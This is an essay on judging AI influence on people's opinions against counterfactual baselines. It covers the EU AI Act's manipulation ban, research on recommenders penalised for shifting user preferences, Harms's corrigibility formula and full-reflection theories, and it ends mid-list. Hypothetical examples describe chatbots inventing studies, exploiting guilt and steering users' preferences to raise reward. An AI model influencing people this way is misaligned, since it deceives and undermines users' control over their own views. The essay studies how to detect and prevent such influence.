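# Judging AI influence by whether people would have reached the same view unaided

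## What the test asks and what "unaided" can mean

People ask AI systems about politics, money and medicine, and some of them come away with a different opinion. Often that is what they wanted, since an adviser who never changed anyone's mind would be of little use. But a system that can inform people can also steer them, and there is no agreed way to tell the two apart. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviewed the attempts he knew of in AI-safety research and judged that none helped much with the kind of AI he works on. One family of proposals uses a counterfactual test, meaning one based on what would have happened otherwise. The test is whether the person would have come to the same view without the AI.

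Take a voter in the United States who is cool on a $20 federal minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for), she puts herself at 3. She talks the proposal over with a chatbot for half an hour and afterwards puts herself at 7. What would have to be true for that change to be legitimate, in the sense that the new view is still properly her own and nobody has wronged her in bringing it about? One could ask whether the chatbot's facts were right, whether it hid what it was doing, or whether she is glad of the change. The *convergence standard* is a different kind of answer:

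> An AI's influence on a person's view is legitimate if the person ends where they would have ended unaided.

If the test uses only "if", it can clear an influence but never fault one, so anyone who wants to use it to object to a chatbot's conduct has to read it as "if and only if". "Where" also has to be read loosely, because people don't hold opinions that precisely, and ratings of 7 and 6.5 should probably count as a match. The main difficulty is the meaning of "unaided".

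### A difference, and an acceptable difference

In statistical notation, Y(1) is the view the voter holds after the AI's influence, which is 7, and Y(0) is the view she would have held at the same moment without it. Statisticians call these two views *potential outcomes*. The difference the AI made is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes occurs for any given voter, so we can only infer this voter's Y(0).

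Her starting point of 3 is a poor stand-in for Y(0) because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, people change without anyone manipulating them. Many of these changes do them good, as when a news recommender keeps its user informed. A before-and-after comparison can also miss the chatbot's influence. Suppose the voter starts at 3 and is still at 3 after using the chatbot for a month. If a month of ordinary reading would have moved her to 6, the chatbot has held her back three points, but the comparison shows no change.

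The size of the difference does not show whether it was acceptable, because the chatbot could have moved her four points in very different ways. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions of these.

They use *persuasion* to mean any influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, as when the chatbot gives the voter an accurate account of what happened to jobs and prices where wages rose.

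*Deception* means instilling false beliefs. The chatbot cites a study that does not exist.

*Coercion* works through incentives a person cannot resist, such as an imminent threat to her body. It differs from the other kinds of influence here because a threat mostly changes what people do and say rather than what they believe. A frightened voter might report her view as a 7 when it is still a 3.

*Manipulation*, very roughly, is influence that is neither force nor honest reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues define it for AI as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to weaken a person's control over her own decisions. For example, a chatbot might notice that a voter feels guilty about what she pays her cleaner, and bring up the cleaner whenever she raises a doubt.

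The boundaries between these terms are not settled. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion, while other writers reserve the word "persuasion" for honest argument. Carroll and colleagues report that many theorists emphasize covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of the attempt to change her. Real conversations also mix these kinds of influence. A fitness coach may cite good evidence on the benefits of exercise while shaming the client about her body.

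The honest account, the invented study and the play on guilt could each leave the voter at 7 when she would otherwise have stayed at 3, so Y(1) − Y(0) is 4 in all three cases. That difference alone gives no reason to treat the honest chatbot better than the dishonest one. The convergence standard needs either a better comparison or a reason to accept this one.

### Three readings of "unaided"

On the plainest reading, "unaided" means that the AI did nothing. The unaided view is then Y(0), what the voter would have thought with her usual newspapers, friends and limited time. This is the *no-AI baseline*.

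On a more demanding reading, a person's unaided view is the one she would reach with ample time, good information and good conditions for thinking. Byrnes's essay describes this *reflection baseline* as a way to tell counsel from manipulation. On this account, an AI counsels her if it pushes her towards the conclusions an idealised copy of her would reach with unlimited time, and manipulates her if it pushes her away from them. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he does not know how to train an AI to aim for counsel in this sense.

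On the third reading, the *deliberation baseline*, the comparison is with how people's views change after balanced, structured discussion with others. The usual model is the *deliberative poll*, in which organisers poll a random sample of citizens, brief them, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again.

"Unaided" is an odd word for some of these readings, because the voters in them have help. The idealised voter has a limitless library, and the voter in the deliberative poll has briefing papers, experts and fellow citizens to talk to. The readings have only one thing in common, which is that they exclude the influence being judged.

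They can easily disagree about the same conversation. Suppose the chatbot argued honestly, and suppose that we could somehow look up the three unaided views:

| What "unaided" means | The voter's unaided view | Does her 7 match it? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | No |
| Her own full reflection | 7 | Yes |
| Balanced discussion with others | 5 | No |

The numbers are invented but plausible. Left alone, she would not have thought about the minimum wage again. With a free year and a good library, she would have found the evidence for a higher wage convincing. After talking with a café owner from rural Mississippi and a home carer from Seattle, she would have moved only part of the way, because $20 means something different in each place.

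The no-AI baseline is not always the strictest of the three, because it includes any bad influences that would have reached the person without the AI. Suppose the voter's brother was about to send her a video built around a made-up statistic, which would have moved her to 7, but the chatbot gave her the same statistic first. Y(1) and Y(0) are then both 7, so the chatbot's falsehood passes the test. It fails on the full-reflection reading, because on full reflection she would have seen through the statistic and stayed at 3.

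Byrnes's formulation also differs from the convergence standard in that it concerns the direction of the push rather than where the person ends up. If full reflection would have taken the voter to 5, the chatbot moved her toward her considered view but then two points past it, leaving her as far from it as she began. This fails the convergence standard, but a test of direction gives no clear result without a rule about overshooting.

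### If "unaided" just means Y(0)

If we use Y(0) in the convergence standard, the influence is legitimate if and only if Y(1) equals Y(0). But that is also the condition for the AI having made no difference to her view. Asking whether the influence was legitimate is then the same as asking whether the AI changed her view, and any influence that changes it fails, however honest.

This matters because people have proposed something very like it. Max Harms, writing in 2024 about how to build AI systems that stay open to human correction, could find no formal way to separate good changes to a person's values from bad ones. As a stopgap he suggested penalising the AI for both, by comparing the person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing. Harms himself called this a bad choice, since it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks it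 worse than Harms allows, because telling someone plain facts can change what she wants. (He later added that this may be an overstatement, pointing to a reply from Harms.)

Harms and Byrnes focus more on values than on policy opinions, but the same point applies to both. Suppose the voter believes that hardly anyone in her state earns less than $20 an hour. The chatbot tells her the true number, which is much larger, and she changes her view. If the standard counts that change against the chatbot, a chatbot can reliably pass only by telling her nothing she would not have learned anyway.

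Anyone who wants to keep the standard and also wants useful AI therefore has to give something up. One option is to change the baseline to the view the voter would reach after reflection or deliberation. Either baseline lets the AI improve on Y(0), since with more time or better company she would also have learned the true figure. But she would hold that view only under conditions that somebody has to specify, and different conditions may give a different answer.

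The other way is to keep the no-AI baseline but make the comparison at a later date. On the evening of her conversation with the chatbot, the voter is at 7 and would have been at 3 without it. Suppose the same evidence would have reached her through the newspapers over the winter, so that she would have been at 7 by spring anyway. The chatbot then brought her to the same view sooner. That is an attractive claim to make for an AI, and it fits how most people think about a good reference book.

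The standard doesn't say when to measure the voter's view. If she casts a ballot in November, her view in November is the one that counts, even if the gap would have closed by April. Measuring late also misses lies whose effects wear off. Suppose the chatbot moved her to 7 with the invented study, but she forgot about it and by spring was back at 3, where she would have been all along. The influence would pass the test if measured in spring. I don't think many defenders of the standard would want that result, so a later endpoint probably needs some account of what the influence did in the meantime.

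### The counterfactual already in European law

Legislators have used a comparison of this kind too. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that distort people's behaviour, "causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". That clause alone would catch any successful advertisement, so the ban has further conditions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out:

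- Someone must place the AI system on the market, put it into service or use it.
- The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The "otherwise" clause belongs to this condition.
- The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

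All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between technique, distortion and harm, and the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. In the notation above, a gap between Y(1) and Y(0) is necessary but far from sufficient, and acceptability depends on technique, impairment and harm.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There is little experience with it so far. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026, and that member states had few concrete cases to go on. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on that date, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). In July, the European Union's *Regulation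 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, but left point (a) unchanged. The guidelines remain non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

The word "otherwise" is as ambiguous in the European Commission's guidelines as "unaided" is elsewhere. In one passage, the Commission compares the person's decision with the one she would have made without the manipulative technique. In another, on deceptive chatbots, it compares her decision with the one she would have made if she had never encountered the AI system or its deceptive content. In a third, it uses what she might have decided had she been "fully aware of the influences at play", which is closer to the reflection baseline. These comparisons can give different results. Suppose the voter would be at 3 without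 a chatbot and at 6 after using an honest one. If a dishonest chatbot takes her to 7, it has moved her one point compared with the honest chatbot and four points compared with no chatbot.

The Commission tells authorities to ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, an approach borrowed from consumer law. Authorities therefore do not have to work out any particular voter's Y(0). They may look at specific individuals instead only if the average member's response is difficult to assess, for instance because the system tailors its manipulation to each person.

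Article 5 would probably not help the voter. If the chatbot argued honestly, it engaged in lawful persuasion. If it invented the study, the technique may qualify as deceptive, though the Commission would not normally count a chatbot's incidental error as deception when the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission's account of distortion includes the forming of opinions and beliefs, but the Act still requires a decision, and moving from 3 to 7 on a survey scale is hardly a decision. Even if she later voted differently, someone would have to show significant harm, which the Commission explains mainly as physical, psychological, financial and economic damage.

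## The view that AI should leave people where they would have been without it

Researchers have good reasons to keep returning to the no-AI baseline, even though it seems to have a fatal defect as a test of legitimacy. Under this baseline, a chatbot that changes the voter's mind has failed, however good the reasons it gave.

One argument for the no-AI baseline is that it is neutral about which views are right. If a company judges its chatbot by whether people end up with accurate or well-considered opinions, it has to decide what counts as an accurate opinion on a $20 minimum wage. Under the no-AI baseline, the company only has to estimate what each person would have thought anyway, and the rule is the same for socialists and libertarians.

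*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives some idea of why that matters. Of its respondents, 18% opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users, making this one of the most disliked traits. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias, but in opposite directions. One complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one. A company can't satisfy both by choosing which opinions its AI promotes, but it might by having the AI promote none. Still, 18% is a minority, and someone who dislikes an AI that argues for a position may be happy to change her mind after it answers a question.

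The baseline also removes the reward for steering people. A system that earns points for satisfied users can raise its score by giving people what they want, or by getting them to want what is easy to give. If its designers subtract points for every departure from what people would have wanted anyway, changing what people want no longer raises the score. The designers don't have to recognise manipulation, which helps because there is little agreement about what it is.

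### Penalising a recommender for changing its users

Micah Carroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has worked on this idea in several papers. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) applied it to recommenders, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees next. In their model, the recommender offers the user a short list of items at each step, and she picks one. They represent the item and her preferences as lists of numbers and combine the two to calculate the item's value to her, which they call engagement. Her preferences then shift slightly, depending on what the recommender showed her.

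Designers often train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. If people who love cycling videos click more predictably than people with mixed tastes, such a recommender can increase its reward by first turning its users into cycling enthusiasts, even if nobody intends this.

Carroll and colleagues listed a few changes of preference they were willing to trust, which they called "safe shifts", and treated distance from these as a warning sign. They did not try to define which changes are bad. In the crudest safe shift, the user simply keeps the preferences she started with. But people's preferences change even without a recommender, and few people would want one that prevented this.

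So they added the *natural preference shift*, the change a person's preferences would undergo without the system's steering. To define it, they imagined an "omniscient" user who could see and digest all existing content and had full control over how her preferences developed. Because nobody can collect data on such a user, they replaced her with an ordinary user whose recommender picks items at random. Random items also influence people, but they aren't chosen to serve a goal.

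This substitution is a bigger change than it looks. A user who has digested everything ever posted is close to the reflection baseline, but Carroll and colleagues also describe the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender, which is the no-AI baseline. A user who watches random videos fits neither baseline. She isn't well informed, and without a recommender she would be following people her friends had mentioned or reading a book, not watching random videos.

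To measure the distance from a safe shift, they take the items the user actually picked and ask how much she values them now, and how much she would have valued them with her safe-shift preferences. The distance is the difference, averaged over chance and added up over all steps:

> D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item she picks at step t, uₜ represents her preferences at that step, and sₜ represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. If she values a cycling video at 8 but would have valued it at 2 without being steered, that step adds 6.

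For training, they combined engagement with the two distances, one from her initial preferences (u₀) and one from her natural preferences (nₜ). After some rearranging, the recommender has to maximise, over all the steps, a weighted sum of what its items are worth by three sets of preferences:

> E[xₜ·uₜ + a(xₜ·u₀) + b(xₜ·nₜ)]

In the experiments, the weights a and b were both 1, so all three terms counted equally. This objective penalizes influence without banning it, since a recommender can still change its users if the extra engagement outweighs the loss on the other two terms.

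Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences, let alone the ones she would have had with a different recommender. They based the users' behaviour on an economic model in which people drift towards tastes they expect will be well served. They also gave recommenders an incentive to manipulate. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more reward by steering people towards those tastes. In the "oracle training" version, the recommenders trained directly on these simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could see.

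| Value of the chosen items, judged by | One step ahead, no penalty | One step ahead, penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 12.90 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

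Reinforcement learning without a penalty produced the most engagement (7.49), but the items users chose scored −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, that score rose to 4.57, and the total rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Without a penalty, recommenders that optimized only one step ahead also shifted users' preferences, though less.

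The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the total, so its rise mostly shows that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree with that description. The ranking held when they trained on a learned model of the users instead. All this is good evidence that the method works in a setting built to display the problem, but it doesn't show how far real recommenders shift people.

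Subtracting one row from another gives the distances. Users of the unpenalised system ended up 8.58 from their natural preferences, and users of the penalised system ended up 0.71 from theirs. Measured from their initial preferences, users of the penalised system are at −0.93, because they would have valued the items more at the start than they do now. The distance can be negative because D measures only whether a person's unsteered self would like what she is now choosing, not how far her preferences have moved.

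### Bob the conspiracy theorist and Derek the poet

Engineers usually describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which replaces the fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she rates the AI's actions. Since the AI's actions can change θ, they can change the standard by which she rates them.

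To say what counts as influence, Carroll and colleagues assume an idle policy, under which the AI always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the person's successive cognitive states under that policy. An AI influences her if its own policy produces a different distribution:

> P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the AI's policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the idle policy)

This standard is stricter than comparing Y(1) with Y(0) on a single date. Without a chatbot, the voter would have read the evidence in the newspapers over the winter and reached 7 by spring. A chatbot that gets her to 7 in November has influenced her by this standard, because she reached the same view by a different path.

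Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that all influence is wrong. They ask what an AI should maximise when people change, and two of the objectives they compare use the natural reward evolution. Under the *natural shifts reward*, the AI scores each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had at that moment if it had been idle:

> maximise E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | the idle policy) × R_θ(step t)]

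Under the *constrained real-time reward*, the AI scores each step by the person's actual reward function at that moment, but it may use only policies that leave her natural reward evolution exactly as it was:

> maximise E[Σₜ R_θₜ(step t)], provided that P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the AI's policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the idle policy)

Bob is the simplest test. An AI can show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he stays or goes back to being his old self. He rates the AI's actions like this:

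| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, an idle AI earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. An AI that shows him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, it will convert him. (Over two steps it wouldn't, since idleness earns 20 and conversion 0.)

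Both objectives based on the idle policy protect Bob. Under the natural shifts reward, the unconverted Bob scores all three steps, because he would have stayed unconverted if left alone. He gives 30 to idleness and −300 to conspiracy theories. Under the constrained real-time reward, the AI is not allowed to convert him.

Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, leads to a different result. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he never gets round to it. An AI could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10.

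If the AI had done nothing, Derek would have been ambitious. The natural shifts reward therefore scores every step by the ambitious Derek's preferences, and the ambitious Derek wants to write poetry. So the AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. After ten steps as a poet, his total is −100 by his current preferences, because the AI has been satisfying preferences he would still have only if it had left him alone.

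An objective built on the no-AI baseline can therefore call for the kind of influence the baseline was meant to discourage, because serving the preferences a person would have had unaided can still involve influencing them. Carroll and colleagues list the 2022 recommender method as similar to the natural shifts reward, so that method probably shares this weakness. The constrained real-time reward, by contrast, leaves Derek alone.

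They compared eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Whose reward function scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had with an idle AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
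| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, with his natural evolution unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

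Only the constrained real-time reward and the paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, spare both men without requiring the designer to pick a correct set of preferences. Both work by having the AI do nothing, which is all the constrained real-time reward allows in most of the paper's examples.

### When the unaided path is a bad one

People sometimes want an AI to change what they would otherwise do. Diana, for example, is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she would hate now (−100, compared with 10 for being left in peace). Once energised, she would be glad of the nudges (100) and would resent their absence (−100). These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only the numbers and protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues point out that this may be right, since Diana could have good reasons for wanting to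 be left in peace. But many people who are disturbed by what happens to Bob will hope that the trainer nudges Diana.

Some products are meant to change people, such as the educational assistants and therapy chatbots that Carroll and colleagues mention. They list as a weakness of both objectives based on the idle policy that these objectives rule out helping people improve beyond their natural evolution. The baseline suits a video app better. Few people open one to have their tastes changed, so a big departure from what they would otherwise have liked is a fair reason to look more closely, which is how the 2022 paper proposed to use safe shifts.

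People can also come to hold bad views without AI. Suppose Bob's brother-in-law would have made him a conspiracy theorist by summer. Bob's natural reward evolution then includes becoming someone who gives 100 to every conspiracy theory the AI shows him. The natural shifts reward therefore favors showing him conspiracy theories from summer on.

This weakens the claim to neutrality, because the no-AI baseline favors some influences over others even though it favors no opinion. Whatever effect the brother-in-law, the advertisers and the local radio station would have had on Bob counts as natural, and only the AI's effect has to be justified.

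Harms's 2024 formula has the same trouble. He wanted a score for *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's readiness to stay under human correction, and he multiplied two things:

> corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is how much the AI adds to a person's power compared with an AI that does nothing, where her power is the extent to which her own actions make the world better by her own values. Similarity compares the values she is likely to have given what the AI does with those she would likely have if it did nothing. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions of values don't overlap, to 1, when they are identical. *Harms* includes similarity because an AI that pursued only empowerment would reshape a person's values if that made her more powerful. Under the formula, an AI that doubles the power it adds but halves the similarity gains nothing.

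Harms adopted this stopgap for toy problems and later warned readers that the whole formalism was critically flawed. One flaw appears when the voter asks her AI to filter out propaganda that would otherwise have changed what she cares about. With the filter on, her values differ from what they would have been had the AI done nothing, so similarity falls and the AI loses points for doing as she asked. When a reader raised this problem, Harms agreed and said it was worse than that, because in the extreme case the AI might manipulate her itself, on behalf of the people who would have manipulated her had it been idle.

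### Facts, plans and values

In the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Harms answered Byrnes's objection about plain facts by distinguishing terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, from the plans for getting them. If an AI tells Harms that the store is closed, he gives up his plan to go there and his values don't change, so his stopgap permits this. But the AI should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. This holds even if the stories are true, since Harms said he was worried about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts.

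Byrnes still didn't find the stopgap useful after this reply, because he didn't see how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he works on.

Much ordinary advice is still acceptable under Harms's distinction. Say the voter has always cared about low-paid workers, and opposed a $20 minimum wage only because she thought it would help hardly anyone. When the chatbot tells her how many people in her state earn less than $20 an hour, she changes her opinion of the policy but not her values.

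The same reasoning also excuses the chatbot that invents a study. It changes only her beliefs about the world, and Harms's similarity term compares only values. His empowerment term might penalize the lie, since people with false beliefs are worse at getting what they want, but then the objection to the lie wouldn't come from comparing her values with the no-AI baseline. The rule on pigs also seems too strict. Some people who have never thought about how farms treat pigs would want to know, and would want to care more if the facts warranted it.

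An engineer may be able to address the worry about rewards without a baseline, by trying to build an AI that gives people relevant information and has no stake in what they end up wanting. Byrnes sees much merit in this approach but thinks it would produce a bad explainer. To teach someone a new and unintuitive idea, the AI has to notice where she is confused and look for ways to clear up the confusion, and what she comes to believe will affect what she wants. A reader of his essay suggested a compromise, in which the AI tries to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to influence their conclusion. The voter's chatbot would then check that she understood the figures on low pay, and would get no reward if she moved to 7. This keeps much of the appeal of the no-AI baseline without requiring her to stay at 3.

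### What it means for an AI to do nothing

All these proposals require a definite meaning for "the AI does nothing." Carroll and colleagues admit that this is hard to define in practice, and advise extra caution about influence where it is especially hard.

A recommender always has to show something, so it can't simply do nothing. In 2022, Carroll used a random choice of items to represent inaction. A 2024 paper's example about clickbait used ordinary news, on the grounds that a recommender based on upvotes would show that by default. The paper calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Ranking by upvotes is also an algorithm that shapes what people see, so the example compares one AI system with a simpler one.

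A chatbot can at least stay silent, but then its user will probably ask another chatbot. If ten popular chatbots all give the voter the same slanted account of the minimum wage, she would still move to 7 if any one of them stayed silent, because she would hear the account from the others. Each company can truthfully say that its product made no difference to her, although she would have stayed at 3 if all ten had been silent. Judging the ten together solves that problem, but it requires an estimate of what people would think without chatbots, which becomes harder to make the longer people live with them.

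Harms noticed that the baseline can itself include an AI's influence. If an AI never did anything, its owner would switch it off and build a new one. If the new AI would have changed the owner's values over the years, that change is part of the baseline, and the original AI scores higher if it makes the same change itself.

### Looser versions of the baseline

Harms answers several of these problems by making the comparison local. Harms supposes that every minute the AI has a one in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for that minute, and otherwise behaves normally. The baseline is what the person would value if the AI froze right now. One idle minute isn't long enough for her to switch the AI off and build another. The AI can also help protect her, for example by building a filter against propaganda if she asks for one, because at any given moment her values are about the same whether or not it freezes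 for the next minute.

But a comparison that misses a filter's slow effects will also miss slow steering. A chatbot that moved the voter by a hundredth of a point per minute would take her from 3 to 7 in under seven hours of conversation. Yet if the chatbot had frozen for any one of those minutes, her view would not have been noticeably different.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a "bounded influence" rule that would catch this. The rule compares a person's preferences under the AI's policy with her preferences under a reference policy, and limits both the total divergence over a period and the shift in any single step. The slow chatbot would stay within the single-step limit but reach the limit on total divergence. The reference policy depends on cultural and developmental context and need not be inaction; "minimal intervention" is only one possibility.

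An allowance is more realistic than a ban, since it permits teaching. But somebody has to set the two limits, and neither depends on the quality of the influence, so an invented study counts as much as a real one. A single true figure might break the cap by moving the voter four points in a minute, while a slow campaign of half-truths stays within it.

ParetoUD, the remaining objective from the 2024 paper, allows influence when nobody the person could become would object to it. The designer lists every reward function she could come to have under some policy of the AI's. A policy is "unambiguously desirable", the UD in the name, if every one of those reward functions rates it at least as highly as inaction:

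> EU_θ(the AI's policy) ≥ EU_θ(the idle policy), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total score under the reward function for θ. The AI must choose a passing policy such that no other passing policy scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. Inaction always passes, so at least one policy is always allowed.

Under this rule, the voter's chatbot could tell her the true number of low earners, provided that she would prefer to know it both before and after hearing it. Three steps of conspiracy theories score −300 against 30 by Bob's original preferences, so the rule forbids them, however much his converted self would like them. The rule gets stricter as the AI gets more persuasive, because an AI that can change a person in more ways has to satisfy more versions of that person. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the rule would allow only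 inaction, and suggest that this may be a reason to reconsider building the system.

Requiring unanimity doesn't guarantee that the AI will use decent methods, though. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, which they admit is implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. The frightened Charlie is miserable and rates his situation at −5, but he would rate being left alone no higher. Under ParetoUD, the AI therefore scares him, a result that Carroll and colleagues marked as hard to assess.

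## The view that AI should move people towards what they would conclude on full reflection

Under the no-AI baseline, the standard is the view the voter would have reached anyway, however little she knew. The reflection baseline instead uses v*, the view that her idealised copy would reach.

Byrnes raises it in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, without adopting it, as a way to tell counsel from manipulation. In symbols, the distinction comes to this:

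> counsel: |Y(1) − v*| < |Y(0) − v*|
>
> manipulation: |Y(1) − v*| > |Y(0) − v*|

The AI counsels her if it leaves her closer to v* than she would otherwise have been, and manipulates her if it leaves her further away. So applying the test still requires knowing Y(0), to establish which way the AI moved her, as well as v*.

In return, this view permits teaching. When the chatbot tells the voter how many people in her state really earn less than $20 an hour, it gives her a figure that her idealised copy would also have found. If v* is 7 and the figure moves her from 3 to 7, the chatbot has counselled her. Educational assistants and therapy chatbots can be acceptable for the same reason.

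On this view, the AI's influence is also no longer the only one that needs justifying. If Bob's brother-in-law is turning him into a conspiracy theorist, and reflection would have kept Bob as he was, then the brother-in-law is pushing him away from v*, and an AI that counters that influence is counselling him.

The test works less well for lies. Suppose v* is 7 and the chatbot uses its invented study to move the voter there. She is now closer to v*, so by this test the chatbot has counselled her on the minimum wage. A defender can reply that she now believes in a study that doesn't exist, and that the chatbot has pushed her away from what her idealised copy would think about the study. But this reply works only when a trick leaves her with a false belief. If the chatbot had played on her guilt about her cleaner instead, she might have no false beliefs, only a view that she would have reached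 on reflection for better reasons.

### What the theories add to a person

Philosophers worked on this idea for decades before anyone applied it to AI. Most of them wanted to define what is good for a person rather than judge which influences on her are acceptable. The simplest definition is that something is good for her if she wants it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the obvious counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug because she doesn't know its long-term effects. The natural fix is to ask what she would want if she knew about those effects.

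The American philosopher Richard Brandt turned this into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", though it isn't a form of treatment. A person repeatedly confronts their desires with the relevant facts and logic, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it wouldn't survive this, and rational otherwise. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett lists what Brandt excluded from the procedure: the prestige of the speaker, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Brandt thought each of these could introduce somebody's values unnoticed, and the same exclusions would be reasonable rules for a chatbot.

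The outcome of Brandt's procedure depends on the person's own psychology, not on anyone's judgment of it, and Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life may never shift. Sennett objects that an alcoholic may understand exactly how drink has harmed him and still want it, which makes the desire rational by Brandt's definition. Derek's wish to be a poet would also count as rational if he still had it after a vivid preview of how much he would hate the life.

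Peter Railton, another American philosopher, appealed instead to the advice a person's fully informed self would give. In his 1986 account, which Shemmer quotes, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation fully and vividly informed, with no errors of thought and no lapses in matching means to ends. This change addresses cases like a labourer who never learned mathematics. His fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to prove more, but that desire is little guide to what is good for the labourer. Railton asks what the informed self would want the labourer to want.

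Railton's account requires the informed self to adjust its desires to suit somebody else, but Shemmer argues that Railton doesn't supply a standard for the adjustment. An informed self that wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the labourer might wish him ill. Railton can't fix this by requiring the informed self to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what he set out to define. The account also transfers badly from desires to beliefs. A fully informed self might want a frightened patient not to know her diagnosis, and an AI that followed this advice would keep the truth from her.

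Brandt and Railton allowed that different people could end up wanting different things. Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, argued more ambitiously in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever desires they started with. He held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which means having all the relevant true beliefs, having no false ones and deliberating correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires coherent.

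If Smith is right, v* is much easier to handle, because everyone has the same endpoint on questions of value. But convergence is a strong claim, and the philosopher David Sobel challenged it in a 1999 article. It is hard to see which fact or rule of logic would make a coherent person who cares only about her own family care equally about strangers.

The version best known in AI safety comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher, wanted to know what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity. His answer was to do what people would wish if they met several conditions:

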